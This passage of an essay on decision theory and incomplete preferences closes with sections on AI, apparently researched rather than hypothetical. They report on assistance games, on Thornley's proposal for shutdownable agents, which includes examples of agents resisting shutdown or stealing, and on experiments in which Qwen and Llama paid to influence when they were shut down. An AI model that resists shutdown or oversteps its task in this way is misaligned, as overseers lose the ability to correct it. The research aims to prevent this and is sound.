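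If Jones were Savage's ideal person, spelling out more of this could not change his mind, because everything he had not made explicit would already count implicitly. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) rejects this ideal, calls such changes of mind "a fact of life" and recommends enlarging the small world as deliberation goes on. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that Savage confined his theory to small worlds because only there can a person examine every possibility beforehand and adjust their judgements until those judgements are consistent. In a larger world, a surprise can reasonably lead someone to reverse their view of which of two events is more likely.

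A small world can also mislead when the person's choices are consistent. Suppose Jones thinks a warm summer and a cold one equally likely, and a convertible is worth 3 to him in a warm summer and 1 in a cold one. A ticket that wins the car if the summer is warm is then worth 1.5 to him, and a ticket that wins it if the summer is cold is worth 0.5. An observer who assumes the car has the same value to him in either summer will conclude that Jones thinks warm weather three times as likely as cold. The observer might advise him to take a bet that wins $100 if the summer is warm and loses $200 if it is cold. At a probability of 3/4 the bet gains $25 on average, but at Jones's real probability of 1/2 it loses $50.

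Savage proved that a small world can satisfy all his postulates and still give the wrong probabilities in this way, though its utilities will be right. He thought people were unlikely to make this mistake, but he had no practical test for detecting it. Lottery tickets avoid the problem because the number on a ticket has no bearing on what a car is worth. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage later said that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of the difficulty that the value of a consequence can depend on the state.

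Adding the state to the consequence creates a new difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the consequence has to be "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every way of assigning consequences to states, including impossible ones that assign "lemonade in hot weather" to a cold day.

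Shafer (1986) concludes in *Savage Revisited* that small worlds are frameworks people construct to make judgements. On this view, an expected-utility calculation is an argument by analogy with a gambler in a game of pure chance, and the analogy may be good or bad.

### Desirability without worlds

In a footnote, Savage remarks that a small world needs only a suitable collection of events, not states. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory on events alone, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In Jeffrey's theory, beliefs and preferences both apply to propositions, such as "it rains on Saturday" or "Ana rents the noisy flat". An act is a proposition that the person can make true.

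Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a desirability U(A). If A and B cannot both be true, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

U(A) is how good the person thinks it would be if A were true, allowing for all the ways it might be true. P(A) is how likely they think A is. The denominator is the probability that A or B is true, so dividing P(A) or P(B) by it gives the probability of that proposition given that one of the two is true. The desirability of "A or B" is therefore the average of U(A) and U(B), weighted by these conditional probabilities. A and B have to be incompatible because otherwise the cases where both are true would be counted twice.

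Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates the rule with a swim. Savage had listed "a refreshing swim with friends" as a consequence, but a swimmer may get cramp. If a swim without cramp has probability 0.19 and desirability 10, and a swim with cramp has probability 0.01 and desirability −40, then the desirability of the swim is (0.19 × 10 − 0.01 × 40) / 0.2 = 7.5. The −40 is also an average. A swimmer with cramp might have a 1 in 20 chance of drowning, which has desirability −800, and otherwise reach the shore, which has desirability 0.

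Bolker assumes that we can always divide a possible proposition further, if only by adding how some coin would land. No proposition then describes a single complete world, so nobody has to value a complete world. The averaging rule also lets a person check their values for consistency by dividing a proposition. If the value they gave the proposition differs from the average value of its parts, they have to revise something.

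Bolker proved that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and also satisfy two conditions called averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when A and B are incompatible, or level with both if they tie. This is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition and does not directly conflict with the choices in Allais's example. Impartiality, which Jeffrey admitted is there "because we need it", ensures that a person's preferences consistently indicate which propositions are equally probable.

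In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) prefer this framework to Savage's because it covers everything the person can consider, including their own acts, and excludes what they think impossible. Ana, for example, never has to rank a gamble in which a coin toss decides the weather, because she thinks that is impossible.

The theory still doesn't fill Ana's gaps, because it requires complete preferences. Her preferences may also fail to reveal her probabilities. Suppose "the rent falls next year" and "the rent does not fall" each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities 1 and −1. We can multiply every proposition's probability by 1 + U/5, where U is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same factor. This preserves the ranking and the averaging rule, provided that every desirability is above −5. A fall in rent now has probability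 0.6 and desirability 0.83, and no fall has probability 0.4 and desirability −1.25. An elicitor who wants Ana's probabilities should therefore ask her for them directly.

### The button that can always wait

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, applied Jeffrey's ideas to the question Armstrong had raised. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, writes that the argument started as a thought about Armstrong's research agenda. Its target is a view Demski calls reductive utility, which has three parts:

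- A world is a possible physical configuration of the universe.
- A rational agent's preferences are a utility function on these worlds.
- A computer could calculate that function, to any desired accuracy, from a description of the world.

If worlds are arrangements of particles and a person values beauty, their utility function has to contain a procedure for finding beauty among the particles. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require this, because the proposition "the garden is beautiful" can have a desirability of its own.

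In Demski's argument about computation, pushing a button on any day, however late, is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. Putting off the push by a day therefore loses nothing, but putting it off forever is the worst outcome. We can write a history of this world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the push and a 0 for every other day. A program can search the string for the 1, but if every digit is 0, it never finishes, because the next digit could always be a 1. No program can calculate this utility function, so reductive utility rules out a preference that is easy to state.

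An agent that values propositions only needs to estimate the probability that it will ever push the button. Demski supposes that it starts with a probability of 1/4 for pushing on the first day, 1/8 for the second, 1/16 for the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. After n days without a push, the probability that it will ever push is 1/(1 + 2^n), so the desirability of its situation falls from 0 at the start to −3.3 after one day and −6 after two. The agent can calculate these values easily, and since pushing now is worth 10, it pushes at once.

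The agent here assigns probabilities to its own future acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi denies that this makes sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that deliberation often needs such probabilities.

Demski's preferred version drops the utility function altogether. It uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones not yet proved or refuted. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't let someone exploit them too easily through bets. Demski concedes that if waiting brought a real benefit, such an agent might put off pushing the button forever while always expecting to push it eventually.

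Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, agrees that agents should not have to define their values in terms of fundamental physics. But in a review of the post, Kosoy calls the case for Jeffrey's framework weak. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change the desirability of those propositions, then prove that the resulting agent behaves well, and Demski's post does none of this. Kosoy also thinks the problem can be solved without giving up utility functions, since a utility function can apply to people or paperclips while the agent learns the underlying physics separately.

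Kosoy doubts that anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute, and gives a case in which Jeffrey's framework doesn't help. Suppose coin flips choose a computer program at random, and someone pushes the button on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. We can easily simulate any finite number of days. But the probability that someone ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, Ω, which no algorithm can compute. The desirability of the whole situation is 20Ω − 10, so no algorithm can compute that either.

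Kosoy adds that with such utility functions there may be no best plan. If pushing the button on day n were worth 10 − 1/n, waiting one more day to push it would always be better.

Demski replies that the aim is to cover every coherent preference, so that the theory doesn't exclude any that people have. Where no plan is best, an agent can try to limit its losses. People also move between languages for describing the world, such as an economist's and a hippie's, and reconciling the values in each may be philosophical work that never ends. Kosoy answers that we shouldn't expect a mathematical principle to do that work. Human preferences change over time, and an AI would have to learn how they change.

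Kosoy's example shows that valuing propositions doesn't make every calculation possible. The objection about language also stands, because a theory that starts from propositions has to specify which propositions exist. Demski later acknowledged setting up a "false dichotomy" by combining the claims that beliefs can attach to events, that values can too, and that the underlying utility function then doesn't need to be computable. Only the third claim depends on endless histories like the button's. Ana, who has to find a flat by the end of the month, can use the first two without the third.

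### Better in the usual range, worse on average

Suppose Ana has found two flats with the same commute and storage. One is on a quiet lane by a river, and the other is on a noisy main road further up the hill. In Armstrong's terms, the lane is y₊ and the main road is y₋. The river floods the lane in 10% of cases. The table gives each flat's value to Ana.

| | No flood (0.9) | Flood (0.1) | Average |
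|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet lane, y₊ | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Main road, y₋ | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |

If Ana's usual range contains only backgrounds without a flood, she prefers the lane for every background in it, and "quiet is better" is a correct partial preference. On Jeffrey's reading, with a 10% chance of a flood, the desirability of renting the lane flat is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, and that of the main road flat is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. The main road flat is more desirable whenever the chance of a flood is above 1 in 26, or about 3.8%.

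The two readings disagree here because the usual range leaves out floods. An option that is better on every possible background is also better on average, provided the probabilities of the backgrounds don't depend on the choice.

They can depend on it even if the choice has no effect on the background. Suppose Ana knows that she tends to be drawn to the river in dry years, though she couldn't say why. Taking the lane flat is then a sign of a dry year, so the chance of a flood is 2% if she takes it and 15% if she takes the main road flat. Jeffrey's rule weights each flat's outcomes by their probabilities given that she takes that flat, which gives 8.8 for the lane and 6.8 for the main road. The lane flat now has the higher value, although her choice doesn't affect whether the river floods.

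Broome shows the problem in a purer form with twins who think alike. Each must act nice or nasty without knowing what the other will do, and each cares only about their own payoff. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Nasty is better for every background, since it gives 7 instead of 5 if the other twin is nice and 1 instead of 0 if the other is nasty. But if there is a 90% chance that the twins act alike, Jeffrey's rule gives nice a value of 4.5 and nasty a value of 1.6.

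Broome notes that most people think it irrational to act nice here, because one twin's choice doesn't influence the other's. Causal decision theorists therefore weight the backgrounds by probabilities that change with the choice only if the choice affects the backgrounds. For Ana, that means a 10% chance of a flood for both flats, so the one on the main road is again the better choice. Herrmann and colleagues point out that Jeffrey's framework is compatible with either rule for choosing. Broome defends the original formula as a measure of value, not a guide to choice. A twin who learned that they were going to act nice would have reason to be pleased, because the other twin would probably act nice too.

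Armstrong's reading suits a lasting record of what a person prefers. Because it requires no probabilities, the record doesn't go out of date with each new flood forecast, and people who disagree about the flood risk can share it. The tables in Ana's CP-net also require this reading. Someone choosing a flat for Ana should use the average weighted by the causal probabilities, because she will have the flat in both wet and dry years. The unadjusted formula is useful for judging how welcome a piece of news is.

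Averaging also has a weakness, because it includes only the possibilities somebody thought of. If Ana had never considered floods, she would have valued the lane flat at 10, and nothing in that number would have shown that floods were missing. A partial preference at least comes with a warning that it holds only within a range.

An elicitor also has to know which reading an answer follows. If Ana says "the main road, all things considered", she may be averaging over floods, and the elicitor would be wrong to record this as a preference for noise. It is safer to ask for her values with and without a flood, and to record the probability of a flood separately. If the town then builds a barrier that cuts that probability to 1%, the averages become 9.4 for the lane and 7.9 for the main road, and the elicitor can update the advice without asking Ana again.

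## Choosing when some options remain unranked

Ana has to rent a flat by the end of the month, even if she hasn't finished ranking them. The elicitor left one pair unranked because her answers conflicted: she would pay $60 a month more for the noisy flat with a short commute when she pictured the journey home, but $90 more for the quiet flat with a long commute when she pictured the night. If the two flats were tied, she could toss a coin. An unranked pair needs more care, because people who treat it as a tie can end up with a worse flat than the one they started with.

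### Telling a gap from a tie

Suppose the landlord of the noisy flat cuts the rent by $20. Ana prefers the noisy flat at the new rent to the same flat at the old rent. If the noisy and quiet flats had been equally good, transitivity would now require her to prefer the cheaper noisy flat to the quiet one. If she still can't choose, the two flats were not equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies it to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and looking after his mother. If he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought, he would be no nearer to a decision.

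The test can mislead when people don't notice small differences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person with a single utility function who can't separate two options unless their utilities differ by more than some threshold. Say Ana's threshold is $30 and the quiet flat is worth $10 more to her. After the $20 discount, the noisy flat is worth $10 more, and she still sees no difference. The elicitor should therefore repeat the test with larger discounts. If Ana still has no preference after a discount of more than twice her threshold, the threshold can't be the explanation. She saw no difference between the flats at first, so they were at most $30 apart, and a discount of more than $60 would make the noisy one better by more than $30, which she would notice.

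Philosophers disagree about what the test detects. Some think one option is better or the two are tied, but the person can't tell which. Wang calls this a minority view. John Broome has argued that "better than" is vague, like "tall", so that for a range of discounts it is neither true nor false that the noisy flat is better. Ruth Chang holds that the flats can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She starts with a pair that is easy to compare, such as the noisy flat and a quiet one at an absurd rent. If we lower that rent a dollar at a time, no single dollar seems to make the two flats incomparable. She concludes that they must still be comparable at the end, even though neither is better and they are not equal. Defenders of vagueness can reply that similar step-by-step reasoning also "proves" that one grain of sand is a heap.

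These views are all consistent with Ana's answers, so the test can't distinguish between them. But they have different implications for whether she should think longer. If she has a preference but doesn't know it, reflection might uncover it. On the other views, there may be no preference to uncover, although she could still form one.

### Several utility functions at once

A set of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked, which a single function can't. Under the unanimity rule, A is at least as good as B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B) for every function u in the set, and A is strictly better if at least one function gives it a higher value. If some functions give A the higher value and others give it to B, the pair is unranked.

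Ana's two answers supply two functions, measured in dollars a month. Each dollar off the rent adds 1 to both.

| | Evening function | Night function |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy flat, short commute | 60 | 0 |
| Quiet flat, long commute | 0 | 90 |

The noisy flat needs a discount of at least $90 to score as high as the quiet flat on the night function, and the quiet flat needs a discount of at least $60 to score as high as the noisy one on the evening function. A smaller discount on either flat leaves the pair unranked.

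Aumann had worked with single utility functions, which rank even the pairs a person leaves unranked. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) used a set of functions instead. They proved that, when there are finitely many prizes, a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity if and only if some set of utility functions represents them unanimously. This means that the person finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The result is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem without the completeness axiom. It doesn't require the functions to correspond to anything in the person's mind.

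### Three rules for choosing

Unanimity determines Ana's preferences, but she still needs a rule for choosing when several options remain. The most permissive rule lets her choose any option as long as there is no other available option she prefers to it. A stricter rule lets her choose only an option that ranks best on at least one function. Benavoli and colleagues give formulas for both rules and note that both allow shortlisting in stages. Ana can apply either rule to one agency's flats, then apply it again to the remaining flats together with another agency's, and she will reach the same shortlist as if she had started with all of them.

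The two rules treat compromises differently. Suppose there are two versions of a third flat, both fairly quiet with a middling commute. The last column gives a mixture that weights the evening function at 60% and the night function at 40%.

| | Evening | Night | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy flat | 60 | 0 | 36 |
| Quiet flat | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Third flat, poor version | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Third flat, good version | 40 | 50 | 44 |

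If the third flat is the poor version, each of the other two is worse than it on one function, so neither beats it and the permissive rule allows it. The stricter rule excludes it because it is not best on either function or on any mixture of them. A good reason to exclude it is that a coin toss between the noisy flat and the quiet one is worth 30 on the evening function and 45 on the night function, which is better than the third flat on both.

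The good version is harder to dismiss because, although it is best on neither original function, it is clearly best on the 60/40 mixture. Adding mixtures to the set changes none of Ana's preferences, because if two functions rank a pair the same way, so does every mixture of them. But it does change which options the stricter rule allows. Anyone who uses that rule should include the mixtures, or the rule rejects sensible compromises just because of how someone wrote the preferences down.

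The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule, which he called inertia, for people who are unsure of the probabilities. They keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution they consider possible. The same rule works with a set of utility functions, where an alternative must be better under every function in the set. Ana therefore stays in whichever flat she already lives in, noisy or quiet. This keeps her from moving back and forth, but the rule doesn't help someone who has no flat yet, and it makes the choice depend on where she happens to live already.

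### Opaque sweetening

Gaps also cause trouble when Ana doesn't know which option she is choosing. Caspar Hare described the puzzle in *Take the Sugar* (2010). In a version adapted to Ana, a rental agent tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes holds the noisy flat's lease and which holds the quiet flat's. The agent then adds a $10 monthly discount to the lease in the right-hand envelope. Ana must pick an envelope without looking inside.

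One argument for taking the right-hand envelope is that it gives her the same even chance of either flat as the other envelope, plus $10. Its average value is also higher under each function, at 40 versus 30 in the evening and 55 versus 45 at night.

According to the other argument, Ana has no reason to care. If the coin put the quiet flat on the left, the right-hand envelope holds the noisy flat at $10 less, and she has no preference between them. She also has no preference if the coin fell the other way. So she already knows that she would not prefer the right-hand envelope if she looked inside.

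Francis and Gustafsson state the two principles that conflict here in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Stochastic Dominance requires a person to prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of outcomes they prefer. Statewise Maximality permits a person not to disprefer a gamble if it is guaranteed not to give them an outcome they disprefer to that of the other gamble. Ana must therefore take the right-hand envelope under Stochastic Dominance, but Statewise Maximality permits her not to.

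Anyone who represents Ana by a set of utility functions and averages over the coin toss is committed to the first principle. That principle seems right for her. Looking inside would remove her reason to prefer the right-hand envelope without giving her a reason to prefer the left, so she may as well take the $10.

### The money pump

In the money pump for circular preferences, a stamp collector pays for a series of trades that leads back to the original stamp. There is a similar argument against preferences that leave some options unranked. Ana starts with the noisy flat.

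1. Someone offers to swap it for the quiet flat. She has no preference, so nothing forbids the swap, and she accepts.
2. The same person offers to swap the quiet flat for the noisy one at $20 a month more than she paid at first. The extra $20 doesn't settle her preference, so again nothing forbids the swap, and she accepts.

She is now back in the noisy flat and $20 a month worse off. Both of her functions rank this below where she began. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such arguments to defend completeness as a requirement of rationality.

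The pump is weaker than the one for circular preferences, because Ana could refuse either swap without going against any preference, whereas the stamp collector prefers each new stamp to the one in her hand. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley stresses that money-pump conclusions are not theorems, since they need substantive assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley suggests that an agent could follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, Ana would refuse the noisy flat at the higher rent after giving it up at the original rent.

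Refusing does not prevent every loss. In a second sequence, the later offer is the noisy flat at $20 *less* than she paid at first, available only if she has already moved to the quiet flat. If she stays where she is at the first step, she ends up with a worse flat than one she could have had. The table compares the rules in both sequences.

| Rule | Later offer is $20 dearer | Later offer is $20 cheaper |
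|---|---|---|
| Take anything unbeaten, one offer at a time | May end with the dearer noisy flat | May keep the original noisy flat |
| Keep the present flat unless the offer beats it | Keeps the original noisy flat | Keeps the original noisy flat |
| Never take anything worse than an option already passed up | Keeps the original noisy flat or ends with the quiet one | May keep the original noisy flat |
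| Choose a plan that no other plan beats, and keep to that standard | Keeps the original noisy flat or ends with the quiet one | Ends with the quiet flat or the cheaper noisy flat |

Only the last rule avoids a loss in both columns. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives a precise version called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent rules out any available plan if it prefers another available plan. From the rest, it chooses one that was also not worse than any plan available earlier. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it avoids sequences of actions that foreseeably leave it worse off, and derives conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences is invulnerable.

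Resolute choice is a related reply. A resolute person makes a plan at the start and carries it out, even if their later preferences also permit something else. This protects Ana too, if she chooses a good plan and can trust herself to follow it.

Foresight helps less without commitment. Suppose Ana foresees both offers but expects to choose at random at the second step. Moving to the quiet flat then gives her an even chance of staying there or ending up in the more expensive noisy flat. On average, this is worth 20 on the evening function and 35 on the night function, while keeping the original flat is worth 60 and 0 respectively. She still has no preference between moving and staying, so foresight doesn't stop her from taking the first step towards a loss.

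These replies have a drawback, because Ana's choice now depends on her past. If she once gave up the cheaper noisy flat and now has the quiet one, she must refuse the more expensive noisy flat, but a newcomer with the same tastes and the same two options may accept it. Critics of such rules worry about "trammelling", in which an agent's past choices restrict it more and more until it behaves as if it had filled the gaps in its preferences. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that choosing a whole plan just moves all the trammelling to the start. This is partly right, since a plan does decide in advance how to treat the unranked pairs it covers, but the decision applies only to that sequence of offers. Ana can plan to end in the quiet flat this month and plan differently next year, which she could not do if she had come to prefer quiet flats.

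### Committees and contracts

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) compares an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and can each veto any change. When two options are unranked, the agent keeps the one it has, because at least one member objects to swapping in either direction. For a finite set of options, such a committee can represent any incomplete ranking without loops. The smallest number of members needed is the ranking's order dimension.

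Two complete rankings are enough to represent Ana's order on the eight flats. The first puts every quiet flat above every noisy one and ranks equally noisy flats by the combination of commute and storage. The second ranks flats by commute and storage first and uses noise to break ties. The two rankings agree on the 22 pairs that Ana has ranked and disagree on the other six.

Wentworth was thinking partly of financial markets, which are hard to exploit yet in general have no utility function. A market's behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on past prices, and the traders never vote to redistribute their own money. He suggests that people may be like this too, with parts that want different things and negotiate.

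Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such a committee is. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members would gain by agreeing to rank the options the committee had left unranked. In their example, John and David share a pizza and must both approve any change of topping. Both like cheese least and sausage most, but they disagree about the rest.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
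|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto, which would let them switch from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni.

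The contract has to balance the two concessions. Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. The table gives the chances, out of 64, of ending with each topping.

| | No contract | Both give up their vetoes | Balanced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |
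| David's average utility | 3.23 | 3.25 | 3.28 |
| John's average utility | 3.23 | 3.34 | 3.28 |

If both give up their vetoes for certain, they both gain, but David gains very little because they end up with anchovy less often. In the balanced contract, John gives up his veto for certain, and David has a two-thirds chance of giving up his, decided by a random draw at the signing. The chance of anchovy is then the same as before, and the only change is that a 3/64 probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni.

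Wentworth and Lorell claim that such an improvement is possible whenever a person prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. Any pair that shows a gap on the small-improvement test meets this condition. For Ana, A is the noisy flat at full rent, B is the same flat with $20 off, and C is the quiet flat. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to commit to more complete preferences, and that preferences are stable only if a utility function can represent them.

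The contract approach has several acknowledged problems. John and David consider only the present offer when they trade, but they think ahead when they sign the contract. This makes sense if someone else designs the agent in advance, but less sense otherwise. John and David also need to agree on how likely each offer is. If they learn something new about the offers, the terms may stop being fair, so the contract would have to specify how to respond to new information rather than set a fixed ranking.

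The argument also depends on the veto rule, the second rule in the table of money pumps. The committee loses because it turns down any swap that either member dislikes. A committee that chose a whole plan from the start would reject the plan in the first column, since the balanced contract gives both members more. It would get the benefit without changing its lasting preferences.

A contract also doesn't show what the committee wanted, because its terms depend on the number of offers. With two offers instead of three, David must give up his veto for certain to keep the chance of anchovy unchanged, even though everyone's tastes are the same. If Ana filled the gaps in her preferences this way, and an elicitor later recorded a firm preference for quiet, that preference would partly reflect which flats she had expected to come on the market.

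### Assistants that force a choice

Benavoli and colleagues examine what happens when an AI system learns from a person whose preferences leave some options unranked. They use an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing what it is. The robot can carry out a new action, do nothing, or defer to the human, who either approves the action or switches the robot off. They prove that if the human has a single utility function and makes no mistakes, deferring is always optimal for a robot that is uncertain about that function. If the human makes mistakes and the robot is certain what the human wants, deferring is never optimal.

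Companies usually train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, without letting people say that neither is better. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies slightly each time. This person's choices look like those of someone with one utility function who makes random errors.

Ana's two functions show the effect. If she gives the evening function a weight of 70% on average, with a typical variation of about ten percentage points, she picks the noisy flat about 84% of the time. The robot infers that she slightly prefers the noisy flat and that her other choices are mistakes. But when someone offers her the same flat at two different rents, both functions rank the cheaper offer higher, and she picks it every time. Her apparent mistakes come from a conflict between two consistent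 views, but a robot that is sure of its estimate would treat them as a reason not to consult her.

Allowing people to answer "neither" removes this problem. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no other action then beats deferring to a human who makes no mistakes, whether or not the robot is uncertain. This is weaker than the earlier result, though they describe the two as essentially the same. Other actions may also be unbeaten, so a robot that picks at random among unbeaten actions might still go ahead without asking. To guarantee that it asks, the designers would have to add a rule such as Bewley's, with deferring as the status quo. The proofs also assume that the robot reasons by Bayesian probability and maximises expected utility.

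### Hard choices for optimisers

Wang argues that current AI agents can't identify a gap. They usually handle several objectives in one of two ways. In the first, engineers give each objective a weight and the agent maximises the weighted total, as when a self-driving car scores possible paths for safety, comfort and progress. This total ranks every pair of options, so it leaves no gaps.

In the second method, the agent lists every option for which improving one objective would mean doing worse on another. Researchers have used it to compare hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers, weighing total deaths against differences in access between regions, and left the final choice to policymakers. The list excludes bad options but doesn't show how the remaining ones compare. Three apples and four oranges can appear on it alongside one apple and seven oranges, whether the person is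 indifferent between them or has no preference at all. The list can also contain pairs that nobody finds hard to choose between, such as Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

This argument works against agents that have only a weighted total or a list of that kind, but not against every program. A program that stored Ana's two functions could run the small-improvement test itself, and would find that $20 off the noisy flat doesn't settle the choice. It could also easily reject the cake, since every function that fits a person's stated preferences would rank it last. The hard part is learning the right set of functions from someone's answers. Benavoli and colleagues report recovering two hidden functions from 100 simulated choices, which is encouraging but much easier than learning from a real person.

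Wang also thinks that an agent that could identify hard choices would be unable to resolve them. People sometimes deliberate until they form a preference, but an agent could only pick arbitrarily unless it were free to change its own objectives. How much this matters depends on the stakes. Picking at random between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday is fine, but a coin toss seems wrong for Sartre's student. An agent choosing for Ana can avoid the problem by showing her the shortlist, if she has time to look at it.

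### Gaps by design

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, so that they don't resist being shut down. A trajectory is everything that happens to an agent until its shutdown, and its length is the number of steps this takes. An agent trained this way could prefer making more paperclips in two steps to making fewer in two steps, but it would have no preference between any two-step trajectory and any three-step one.

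In one example, an agent cares only about paperclips. It can give up one paperclip to resist shutdown, which makes it more likely to keep running for longer.

| | Paperclips if shut down after one step | Paperclips if shut down after two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each length of life and finds that allowing shutdown is better in both cases. It treats the length of its life as a background variable, much as Ana's partial preference for the quiet lane left out the risk of a flood. This reasoning usually goes wrong when an action changes the probabilities. Someone who refuses to pay $10 to protect their car because they would rather keep the money whether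 or not the windscreen gets smashed overlooks that paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Thornley replies that the car owner prefers an intact windscreen to a smashed one, while his agent has no preference between a long life and a short one, so a change in their probabilities doesn't matter to it.

Besides the preference gaps, the proof's main assumption is that an agent with no preference among several outcomes prefers not to sacrifice anything to shift the odds between them. If a wheel decides which flavour of free ice cream you get, and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Given this assumption, Thornley proves that the agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability between trajectory lengths. If it also never chooses an option that another beats, it never resists shutdown when resisting leaves it worse off at one length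 and no better off at any other. He argues that resisting nearly always meets this condition, because it uses up resources.

The assumption is natural for ties but less natural for gaps. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether Ana gets the noisy flat or the quiet one, and she can pay $10 a month to raise the chance of the noisy flat to 70%. Paying raises her average from 30 to 32 on the evening function but lowers it from 45 to 17 on the night function. Her functions disagree, so she has no preference about paying, whereas under Thornley's assumption she must prefer not to pay. Building an agent from a set of utility functions, as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok do, would therefore not be enough for his purpose. Thornley accepts that his agents violate independence, and that money pumps exploiting those violations could push them to change their preferences. He expects such changes to be difficult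 and expensive, and thinks people could make them more so.

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their argument about contracts partly in response to an earlier version of this proposal. It would be a serious problem if agents filled in the preference gaps that keep them safe. Thornley partly answers this concern in later work. A competent agent never completely rules out any trajectory length, so it chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths. He proves that, under some further conditions, its preferences among these lotteries are complete. The gaps affect the agent's training but not the choices it faces when it acts, so it has few opportunities to gain by filling them.

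Ignoring the chance of shutdown also makes the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn a further $100 if nobody shuts it down early. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1% to 99%. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, but this is reassuring only if the first theft does little harm.

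In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the method also makes agents less useful. In his example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained in Thornley's way presses it only half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand coins. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and doubts that the existing arguments about shutdown justify it.

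Experiments give the proposal limited support. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward that penalises choosing the same game length repeatedly. In new test games, these agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than ordinary ones, depending on the training algorithm. However, the score measures the coins an agent collects against the most it could have collected in a game of that length, so it leaves out the loss that worries Thorstad.

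Cullen and colleagues also trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, and tested them in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. The reported average probability of paying fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 after it for Qwen, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama. Paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterward. An agent that fully met Thornley's condition would never pay, so the training brought both models closer to meeting it but left them well short.

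## Acting on stated variables without damaging the unstated ones

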